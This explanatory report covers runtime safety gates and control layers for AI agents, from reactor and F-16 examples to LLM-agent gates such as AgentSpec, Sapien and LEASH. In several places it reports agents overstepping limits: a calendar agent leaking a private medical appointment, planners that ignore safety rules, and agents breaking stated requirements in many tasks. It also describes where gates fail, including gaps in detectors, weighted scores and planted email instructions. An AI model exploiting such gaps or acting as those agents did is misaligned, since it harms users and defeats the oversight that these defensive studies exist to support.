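# Runtime safety gates and risk thresholds for AI agents in high-stakes control

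## What a runtime safety gate does

A runtime safety gate checks the actions an AI agent proposes before they reach the equipment or software the agent controls. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in sequence. The gate can allow an action, block it, change it or refer it to a person. Engineers put such gates on aircraft, road vehicles, robots and industrial plant, and in the 2020s developers began putting them on language-model agents that run commands, move money and send email. A gate works from a specification, the written statement of what it must prevent. An unsafe state is any condition of the world that the specification forbids.

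For example, an agent might control the cooling of a chemical reactor that makes its product in batches. The reaction gives off heat, which coolant carries away through coils in the vessel. The agent sets the coolant flow once a minute. The temperature must stay below 180 °C, but less coolant makes the reaction hotter and faster, so the agent has a reason to run close to the limit. Whenever the gate rejects a setting, the coolant valve opens fully. Full cooling slows the batch and may spoil it, but in this reactor it keeps the temperature below 180 °C if it starts early enough.

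The reactor is invented, but its temperature limit is realistic. In *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed a November 2024 explosion that killed two people in Louisville, Kentucky. The vessel that exploded made caramel colouring and had a temperature limit of 355 °F (about 179 °C). AI played no part in the accident; an ordinary programmable controller ran the steam and cooling water. A vent valve failed shut eighteen minutes before the rupture. The controller kept heating the vessel with steam for about eight minutes, then switched to cooling water when the temperature reached 305 °F (152 °C). The water briefly slowed the temperature rise, but the vessel burst nine minutes later.

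### One proposal, four verdicts

Suppose the batch is at 171 °C with coolant flowing at 40 litres a minute, and the agent proposes to cut the flow to 25. Before the valve moves, the proposal goes to the gate with the sensor readings (temperature, its rate of rise, pressure, and the temperature of the incoming coolant) and a record of what the gate has already allowed in this batch. The record matters because steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm, such as five successive cuts of 3 litres a minute. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for gates on software agents, gives an office example, where an agent may have permission to read customer records and send email, but reading the records and then emailing them outside the company is a breach.

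*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from aerospace control, defines a runtime safety gate as a function that takes the current state and the desired control input and returns the actual input. The gate must first keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. It doesn't need any information about the agent's inner workings.

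For the reactor, the gate has to work out whether full cooling could still hold the batch below 180 °C if it started a minute after the cut. Comparing the current temperature with the limit isn't enough, because a system can be within its limit when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. The Louisville vessel was still 50 °F below its limit when the cooling water came on, but by then the water couldn't remove the heat fast enough.

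If the gate allows the proposal, the valve closes to 25 litres a minute and the agent makes its next choice from the new readings. If the gate blocks the proposal, the setting never reaches the valve and full cooling starts. The gate can also substitute another setting, say 34 litres a minute, the lowest flow from which full cooling could still rescue the batch. Or it can escalate the decision to an operator. Something must then keep the reactor safe while the operator decides, and here that is again cooling. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for governing software agents, ties the time a human has to answer to the action's "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still undo it. With a hot batch, that may be a few minutes.

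Blocking an action is simpler in software than in a physical process. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of gates on tool-using agents, treats a blocked action as having no external effect, and doing nothing can never break a rule of the form "this must never happen". An unsent email, for example, leaks no data. But a reactor keeps reacting while the valve stays still, so a refusal with no fallback amounts to choosing the old coolant flow. In the benchmark *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's interface, the gate returns a short explanation with each refusal, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The screen has not changed in the meantime, as a reactor batch would have.

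Designers differ in how many verdicts they use and what they call them. Ray has three: allow, block and substitute. Errico has five: allow, deny, modify, defer and "step-up". Step-up asks for human approval, and defer suspends an action until better information arrives; this report counts both as escalation. *AgentWall* (2026), a gate for agents that run on a user's machine, allows an action, denies it or requires approval.

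### Watching, advising and acting

A runtime safety gate can stop an agent's action, whereas a monitor only observes the agent or its surroundings and outputs a verdict or a score. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 that had both. A student pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft played audio warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same mechanism works for an AI agent, because it needs only the aircraft's state and the controller's command.

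Monitors are still useful when no gate can help. At Louisville, the pressure reached its limit at 2:54 p.m., after six minutes of cooling had only briefly slowed the rise in temperature. The plant had no alarm on that limit, and the staff kept looking for the fault. According to the CSB, evacuating at that moment would have given them about three and a half minutes to leave the building.

A gate can also check either recommendations to a human operator or commands that take effect directly. If the agent only recommends a coolant flow and an operator sets it, the operator may still reject a bad recommendation that the gate lets through. The same mistake takes effect at once if the agent's setting goes straight to the valve.

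In 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators vetted and carried them out. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took in readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use within a set of safety constraints. The local control system then checked those settings against its own constraints before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would fall back on conventional rules. The developers kept the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used and accepted smaller savings as a result. By their own figures, it still improved cooling efficiency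 by 12 per cent at launch and by around 30 per cent nine months later.

Regulators remain wary of giving AI direct control in heavier industry. Nine government agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-led by the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. According to the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. Human review provides a second check, but it can weaken over time because operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand and may miss problems that the AI misses.

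### Errors, fallbacks and changing conditions

At one proposal a minute, the agent makes about 10,000 proposals a week. Suppose that 100 of them would take the batch to 180 °C, and that the gate refuses 95 of these, along with 198 of the 9,900 acceptable proposals. Its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it allows, is 5 per cent. Its false-block rate, the share of acceptable actions that it refuses, is 2 per cent. Because the two rates have different denominators, most refusals can be needless even when the false-block rate is low, if harmful proposals are rare. Here, 198 of the week's 293 refusals, about two in three, are needless, and each puts a healthy batch under full cooling. For this reason, CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero on its own. For example, a gate that refuses every proposal has a miss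 rate of zero, but it also stops the plant from producing anything.

An episode is one complete run of a task, here one batch from filling to emptying. A six-hour batch contains 360 proposals. Ray counts an episode as unsafe if the agent's executed actions break the specification at any point, so one miss that overheats the vessel makes the whole batch unsafe, even if the other 359 verdicts are correct. The miss rate per action is therefore a poor guide to the risk per batch, which also depends on how many harmful proposals the batch contains.

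The fallback is what happens when the gate refuses an action, such as switching to a backup controller, stopping, holding in a safe state, or asking a human to decide. In the example, the fallback is full cooling, which works only if cooling is available and is the right response. Cooling may not be available when it is needed. The CSB (2009) attributed the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, which killed four employees, to a cooling system that probably failed because of a blocked pipe or a faulty valve. The reactor burst about ten minutes after operators reported the problem. Cooling can also make a reaction more dangerous. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a 1996 explosion at a British dye factory. Operators stopped the feed to an overheated batch, cooled it to 25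 °C, below its required range of 30 to 40 °C, and then resumed the feed. By the time the feed was complete, the available cooling could no longer control the temperature, and the reactor exploded. In a batch that is too cold, ingredients can accumulate unreacted and later release their heat all at once.

Operating conditions are the circumstances for which engineers designed the agent and its gate. For the reactor, they might be one recipe, batches up to a certain size, coolant arriving at 10 to 20 °C, and clean coils. Drift is any change that takes the system outside these conditions. For example, scale can build up on the coils, so that each litre of coolant removes less heat. A hot summer can warm the water supply, or the purchasing department can switch to a cheaper ingredient. The developers can also retrain the agent, which then starts to propose settings that the gate's designers never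 tested. Drift can also be abrupt. At Louisville, water evaporating through the vent normally carried off part of the heat. Once the vent valve had shut, the cooling that had been enough for ordinary batches was no longer enough.

### Why check before the action

Training an agent to behave well changes how often it proposes something harmful, but doesn't limit the risk of any single proposal. Suppose engineers train the reactor agent with a penalty of 1,000 points for overheating, and a certain cut in coolant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it. The expected penalty is one point, so if the faster reaction adds two points, the agent gets more reward on average by making the cut. Besanson argues along these lines that finite penalties do not in general substitute for a hard constraint. A larger penalty raises the gain needed to outweigh the risk, but a large enough gain still outweighs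 it. A gate that works from an estimated probability of overheating also accepts some risk, but the engineers fix that level in advance, and it doesn't rise when a proposal offers a higher yield.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, because it has no performance goals, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the controller. They caution that engineers must still have some confidence in the controller itself before installing it.

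An audit comes after the event, which is often soon enough for an action that someone can reverse but too late for a burst vessel or a payment that has cleared. Errico adds that software agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, so a harmful sequence may be over before anyone opens the log. But audits reveal what gates miss, and they catch excesses that show only in the total. Besanson compared several arrangements on a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds. The version with a gate before each action executed no purchase that broke a hard rule, but the simulated gate could test its rules exactly. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations returned and rose with the errors. An auditor that throttled the agent after it had overspent cut overruns of a softer limit by 89.5 per cent, relative to a system with rule checks alone. *Towards trustworthy agentic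 AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), treats these measures as layers, with gates at the moment of action and logs throughout.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand is statistical and dates to 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a smaller penalty, the classifier should refuse whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds the refusal penalty. Control engineers arrived at the fallback by a different route. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi set out the design known as Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Crenshaw (2008), summarising a later paper by Sha, describes Simplex as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

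*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) combined learning and enforcement in a shield, which either gives a learning agent a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice. Gates on language-model agents followed in the 2020s; the earliest that Ray cites dates from 2023. The reactor's gate can use a thermometer to check whether a batch has reached 180 °C, but whether an email contains private information depends on its meaning. To decide that, a gate must rely on a judge, a learned model that scores the proposed action and is sometimes wrong.

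## Writing down what the gate must prevent

A gate can block only what its specification covers. Before building one, engineers have to decide which actions to check, which outcomes to forbid, and what the gate should do when its checks are inconclusive.

### From possible losses to rules

Checking every action takes time and money, and many actions can do little harm. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of checking on an action's stakes, how easily it can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. The report comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. Its examples of irreversible actions are moving money, deleting data and sending messages. An agent that picks and chains its own tools needs closer checking than one with a fixed workflow, because its failures tend to be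 subtler and to spread. In the reactor, a gate would check every change of coolant flow but could ignore the agent's entries in the batch log.

A scheduling agent can cause harm, even though Partnership on AI lists scheduling among low-stakes tasks. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. When the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and discloses the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues.

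To find such hazards in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk fields to find dangers that arise from how parts interact, even when no part is broken. Engineers list the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and the loss that would follow if the agent failed them. For example, a leak is a loss for the user, who values privacy, and a late notice is a loss for the other people at the meeting, who value timely news. Engineers then work out which behaviour could cause each loss and which losses are serious enough to prevent.

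This gives a requirement in ordinary language, for example that emails about a meeting include only essential details. A gate can't test whether a detail is "essential", so the requirement needs a stricter form. Doshi and colleagues treat all details of an event as private to the people attending it, and the gate refuses any email containing data that must be kept private from its recipient. The design relies on each tool to label its data as public or private. They checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for counterexamples. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to the sequence length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

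A specification also has to cover missing information. Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor stops reporting. If the gate treats a missing reading as normal, one broken wire removes the protection. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract" in which every mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and anything other than a pass blocks the action. The block need not be final. If an agent drafts a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines, the contract makes it refresh the list and try again. Doshi and colleagues take a more lenient approach, in which data labelled "unsure" only prompts a question to the user. Zabolotnii acknowledges that a gate that blocks whenever it lacks information can delay care or shut down a service.

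Published tests of software agents rarely contain rules this precise. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of such agents. Of these, 61 per cent state no requirements, and another 24 per cent give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. In three benchmarks that do state checkable requirements, fixed checks could enforce 74 per cent of them. For 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements, a simple check was enough, usually a test of the inputs to a tool. When the same requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents broke them in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. In one case, an airline's agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken. The 74 per cent figure probably overstates how much fixed checks can enforce elsewhere, because it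 comes from narrow jobs for which someone had already written clear rules.

### Limits, memory and judgement

The simplest rules limit a measured quantity. For example, one rule requires the reactor's temperature to stay below 180 °C, and another requires approval for refunds above $50. The gate compares a number with a fixed value, although for the reactor that number is a prediction of how hot the batch will get.

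Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. It may not transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day, and it may send nothing after the user revokes its access. To enforce the daily cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent someone $450 that day, the gate refuses a further $60, which it would have allowed at the start of the day. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own date could reset the total at any time. For the revocation rule, the gate needs to record only whether the user has revoked access.

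Rules with memory can also govern the order and number of actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate for agents that call tools, has rules that let an agent change a record only after reading it, or make a change at most once, even if it retries after an unclear response.

Some rules depend on details that nobody knows until the agent has started work. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let the agent pay any amount to anyone. Nobody can name the right recipient beforehand either, because the agent has yet to look up the transaction. Sapien, a gate developed at Google, can require the agent to list the transactions first and then allow it to pay only a listed amount to a listed sender. A separate language model writes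 these rules for each task. It sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email can't influence it.

Tiffany and colleagues assessed the rules assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. The rules excluded 93 to 95 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. They also excluded 62 to 85 per cent of those on the longer tasks of Toolathlon, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones, within a few percentage points.

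A rule that depends on earlier events is only as reliable as the record of those events. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into gates, accepts facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. LEANGUARD checks a snapshot of the underlying database and a journal of earlier events. It doesn't accept free text in a tool's output as evidence, because anyone can put a sentence on a web page that the tool reads.

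General-purpose tools make the record harder to interpret. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that the agent copied from a sensitive list of servers and has not rewritten since. The gate can follow the file across steps if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If the agent has only a command line, each event is a string of text, and the gate can apply the rule only approximately. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats trustworthy records of where data came from as a prerequisite for such rules.

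Some rules take judgement to enforce. Ray's assistant, for example, must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient, but it needs a judge to decide whether the email contains personal data. Designers can make errors less likely by keeping the judge's task small. In Sapien, the judge answers a yes-or-no question about particular values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a given document. Doshi and colleagues have each tool label its data beforehand, so that the contents don't need to be judged when the email is sent.

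### AgentSpec, a language for rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing rules for agents built on language models. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when that event occurs, and the response if all the conditions hold. In this notation, the reactor's rule might look like this:

```
rule @keep_batch_coolable
trigger set_coolant_flow
check !can_still_be_cooled
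enforce invoke_action(open_coolant_valve)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition `can_still_be_cooled` is ordinary program code that handles the difficult part, predicting whether full cooling could still rescue the batch. Conditions in AgentSpec are either true or false, never unknown. The programmer therefore has to make this one return false when a reading is missing, or the agent's proposal would go through when a sensor fails.

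Rules in the language can respond in four ways: stop the task, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son. The agent might pick a different Bob, so the rule asks for confirmation before any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member. A rule for self-driving cars takes effect when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres and resets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

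Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules in three settings. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Across all categories, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. Of the 89 programs that passed, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for, and 22 came from a single category, programs that leak information through indirect signals. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

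In the second setting, a household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks once the rules were in place, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 risky scenarios. In the third, a self-driving system obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it might have broken the law. The checks took only a few milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results are good evidence that the language can express useful rules, but they are little evidence of how well it would handle hazards that nobody has described.

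The researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in new cases. The errors often came from taking instructions too literally. When told to protect critical configuration files, the model covered only the files named in its examples. Its rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. For the self-driving system, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios; one rule applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

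### Which rules a gate can enforce

However well a rule is written, a gate can enforce it only if it is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows in a finite history. If the agent breaks such a rule, the record up to some moment is enough to prove the breach, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The temperature limit, the daily cap and the ban on sending after revocation are safety properties. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not, because confirmation could still arrive no matter how long a payment has gone without it.

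Ray proved in 2026 that a gate of this type can perfectly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to tell whether the history plus the proposed action is still acceptable. Perfect enforcement means that the gate lets no violation through and never changes a run that would have complied. Ray assumes that every question in the rule is answered correctly, so the theorem applies to the ban on emailing personal data only if the judge makes no mistakes.

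The payment rule shows why the restriction is necessary. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because the agent may be about to send the confirmation too, and the gate must not interfere with a run that complies. If the confirmation never comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate can't take the money back. The edit automaton, an older theoretical model of enforcement, avoids this problem by holding each payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide at once can't do that. Designers can instead require confirmation before payment. This stricter rule is a safety property.

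The calendar agent has the same problem. Doshi and colleagues want it to email every attendee after each change to an event. A gate can refuse all other actions until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the agent write them. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien has this limit, since an attacker who persuades the agent to stop working has caused no forbidden action, so the gate does nothing. In a physical process, a backup controller can sometimes solve this problem because it can act without waiting for the agent to propose anything.

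Even an enforceable set of rules may contain mistakes. A typing error might leave a condition that no history can meet, so that the rules never refuse anything. Ray proved that for some rule languages, no program can detect this in every case. Two counters are enough to make this impossible, if they can go up and down and the rules can test them for zero. A rule set that tracks a cash balance and a stock level would have two such counters. With them, a rule set can imitate any computer program, and checking whether it ever refuses an action amounts to checking whether that program ever halts, which no general method can do. The gate can still enforce such rules one action at a time, but whoever writes them loses a way of finding errors before deployment.

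Ray also describes a restricted language for which the check is always possible. In this language, totals can only rise. Rules can compare a total only with a fixed number, not with another total, and a rule about one recipient uses only that recipient's total. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the checking program has a finite number of cases to cover. Since recipients don't affect one another, the program can check one and apply the result to all. The memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, but the check may take a long time.

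Even with these restrictions, the language can express daily caps, quotas, a requirement to log in before access, and the ban on sending after revocation. The daily cap needs no counter that resets at midnight, because the gate starts a separate total for each day. The language treats any input the rules don't cover as forbidden, which is another form of blocking on unknown.

People who write more complicated rules can prove particular facts about those rules. *LEANGUARD* expresses its rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and runs the same code that the proofs describe. Neither a proof nor an automatic check can show that the rules cover the right hazards.

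### Adding up risks or letting each one veto

When a specification has several conditions, the gate needs a way to combine them. It can weight each risk signal, add up the results and block the action if the sum reaches a limit, or it can let any single condition block the action.

Suppose the reactor's gate adds up three weighted signals, each equal to 1 if there is a problem and 0 if there isn't. The problems are a failure of the pump needed for full cooling (weight 0.45), above-normal pressure (0.30), and a latest temperature reading that is more than a minute old (0.25). The gate refuses a proposal when the sum reaches 0.6. If the pump fails while the pressure is normal and the reading is fresh, the sum is 0.45, so the gate allows the agent to cut the coolant flow even though full cooling is no longer available to rescue the batch. The normal pressure and fresh reading have in effect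 made up for the broken pump. A veto rule would refuse the proposal. It would also refuse if the pump's status were unknown, whereas a gate that counts a missing signal as 0 would get a sum of 0 and allow the proposal.

Zabolotnii found this example's weights and limit in the documentation of a commercial message-screening product. In that product, a message that is 85 per cent likely to be a request for login credentials scores 0.38 on that signal alone and is not quarantined.

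A weighted sum can avoid this failure. If the reactor's engineers lower the limit from 0.6 to 0.25, the smallest of the weights, any one signal is enough to refuse the proposal. Zabolotnii proved this in general for signals that are either 0 or 1. If each signal sometimes appears alone, the sum and the veto agree on every case exactly when the limit is no higher than the smallest weight. At that setting, the absence of one risk can no longer offset the presence of another. The proof doesn't extend to graded signals such as probabilities.

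Zabolotnii compared the two methods on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Of these, 87 were faulty and 87 were harmless controls. Among the faulty cases, 63 needed to be blocked, for example because the agent was writing outside its permitted folders or hiding a secret key in the file. The other 24 needed human review, for example because the change silently disabled a test. With the product's published weights and limit, the weighted score admitted 56 of the 63 and all 24 review cases. A simpler check of the declared file path admitted 38 of the 63. The veto rule admitted none of the faulty cases and refused two of the controls. When Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the veto rule on every case, including the two mistaken refusals.

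The veto rule let through seven of the 24 review cases on its first run, and achieved its clean result after Zabolotnii extended the detectors that feed it. To test the gate on unfamiliar cases, Zabolotnii had a model from another company write 124 more from the written policy, without seeing the gate. The veto rule and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty cases in this set, while the score with the published weights admitted 78.

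Zabolotnii reviewed each of the 35. Two were faults of the test set-up, and 17 were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, mainly placeholder passwords. The detectors should have caught the other 16, such as login details assembled from fragments across several lines. No detector responded to these, so the gate couldn't have refused them however it combined the detectors. All the cases are synthetic, and Zabolotnii wrote both the gate and the first set, so the percentages don't estimate how many real faults would get through. Still, the choice between a sum and a veto clearly matters when there is a single warning.

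A veto also needs memory when circumstances change between approval and action, so that approval of one version of a file doesn't release a later version. In 18 further hand-written sequences, a veto based only on the current checks chose the right response in 12. The full contract, which also tracks which version of a change a reviewer approved, was right in all 18.

In AgentSpec, any one rule can stop an action. A rule applies only when all of its conditions hold, so adding a condition to an existing rule makes the gate more permissive.

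### Where to place the gates

Most gates on software agents check each tool call just before it runs. AgentSpec can also apply rules after an action returns its result and when the agent declares its task finished. Partnership on AI recommends several layers of checks, arguing that no single check catches every kind of failure.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) placed gates at three points in the work of a robot arm controlled by a general-purpose AI model, the planner. Before the planner starts, a task gate reviews the user's instruction together with the current camera images. It can end the task, for example if the user asks the robot to put a phone in a bowl of water. An action gate then reviews each proposed movement. If the planner proposes carrying a cup of water over a laptop, the gate rejects the movement and the planner looks for another route. A commit gate pauses a long movement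 just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, because conditions may have changed since the movement began. For example, releasing a knife above an empty basket may have been safe at the start but becomes unsafe if someone reaches into the basket.

All three gates use a judge that scores the safety of a proposal from 0 to 1. The task and action gates allow anything that scores above 0.5, and the commit gate allows anything above 0.3. The commit gate is the most lenient, although it guards the steps that are hardest to reverse. The action and commit gates can block a step but can't end the task. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because fast judges make mistakes, and the planner can usually find another safe action after a mistaken refusal. The gates and the planner share 13 written safety rules. Under one rule, the planner must look again, ask or refuse if essential information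 is missing or contradictory, and the user's approval can't override a hard safety limit.

The researchers tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, running each task three times per model. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or was likely to, such as by carrying a knife over someone's hand. A safe success meant finishing an acceptable task or stopping when that was the right response.

| Planner | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe successes without LEASH | Safe successes with LEASH |
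|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

On a physical robot, four of the five models tested caused no harm with LEASH in 13 tasks. The fifth, Grok 4.7, caused harm in five, down from ten. With one run per task, the sample is small. A robot that caused harm in a fifth of its tasks would still get through 13 without causing any about one time in twenty.

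It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the planners without LEASH never received the 13 safety rules. The comparison therefore measures the rules and the gates together, and Zhu and colleagues considered separate tests too expensive. Their records suggest that the rules accounted for much of the improvement. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the rest. GPT-6 Luna, which often ignored the rules, continued to cause harm because it proposed more unsafe actions and some passed the gates.

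LEASH added less than 2 per cent to average task time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it reduced their safe successes on tasks that required the robot to remember earlier instructions, such as one about a user's allergy. GPT-6 Astra's fell from 67 to 49 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 62 to 49 per cent, although neither model had caused any harm on these tasks without LEASH. The commit gate also reviews only gripper opening and pouring, so a hazard that arises at any other point in a long movement goes unchecked.

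## Switching to a backup controller or correcting the action

The reactor's gate has to determine when to fall back on full cooling. Control engineers have studied this problem for decades, more recently under the name run time assurance. Their gates either switch to a backup controller or change the agent's command just enough to make it safe.

### How Simplex works

Simplex, the switching design that Sha and colleagues set out in 1995, has four parts. The main controller does the plant's ordinary work, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. Here it is the AI agent. The backup controller does little except keep the plant safe, so engineers can verify it before they install it. A monitor follows the plant's state, and a switching rule determines whose command takes effect. Each check runs as follows:

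1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the plant will have reached by the next check if that command takes effect.
3. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the gate discards the command and the backup acts.

The backup's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this region by two properties: it contains no unsafe states, and a plant that starts inside it stays inside while the backup is in control. The agent acts only when its command would keep the plant in the region, and otherwise the backup takes control. A plant that starts in the region therefore stays safe whatever the agent proposes.

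Their example is a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed v, with maximum deceleration a, needs v²/(2a) to stop. If it can slow by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 8 metres from 4 metres per second. A rover 5 metres from a wall is recoverable at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Better brakes would enlarge the recoverable region, because it depends on the backup as well as on the rover.

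Engineers still turn to Simplex for new kinds of AI. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

### Why the reactor must switch at 172 °C

So far the reactor's gate has checked one proposal a minute. Suppose it now also reads the thermometer every second and can start full cooling between proposals. The engineers have established that the temperature never rises by more than 2 °C per second, and that it rises by at most 6 °C more once full cooling starts, because the valve takes time to open and the coils take time to draw off heat.

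Full cooling can therefore rescue any batch below 174 °C, which is the edge of the recoverable region. But the switch has to come sooner than that. A batch that passes one check goes unexamined for a second and may gain another 2 °C:

```
switching temperature = 180 − 6 − 2 = 172 °C
```

Under this rule, a batch at 171.9 °C passes. A second later it may have reached 173.9 °C. Full cooling then starts, and the temperature peaks at no more than 179.9 °C.

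An engineer who wants faster batches might prefer to switch at 176 °C, but that can be too late to keep a batch below the limit. A batch that reads exactly 176 °C can reach 182 °C even though cooling starts at once. A batch at 175.9 °C passes the check, may reach 177.9 °C by the next one, and can peak at 183.9 °C. Both batches can overheat even when the thermometer, valve and coils work as designed.

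The interval between checks matters as much as the strength of the cooling. If the gate checked once a minute, with the same worst-case rise, it would have to allow for a 120 °C increase between checks and switch at 54 °C. The 172 °C rule also interrupts batches that are warming slowly and would have been safe at 173 °C. A gate that measured the rate of rise could let some of those batches continue.

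### A backup that has flown

The edge of the reactor's region is a single number, but an aircraft's depends on its speed, its attitude and the terrain ahead. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a system is inside its region. Engineers can compute the region in advance, which makes each check quick but becomes intractable for complex systems and often leaves out many recoverable states. The gate can instead simulate the backup at each check. The simulation has to end in a state where the system can remain safely, such as a car at rest or an aircraft flying in a circle. The further ahead the simulation runs, the more noise and modelling errors distort it.

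The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, takes the second approach. Engineers began fitting it to the jets in autumn 2014. It projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and keeps control until the aircraft is clear. Its designers verified this one manoeuvre in advance instead of having the system compute the best escape each time. Pilots accepted the manoeuvre partly because it matched their training.

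Preventing collisions came third in Auto GCAS's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. It also does so when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Pilots can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose the protection altogether.

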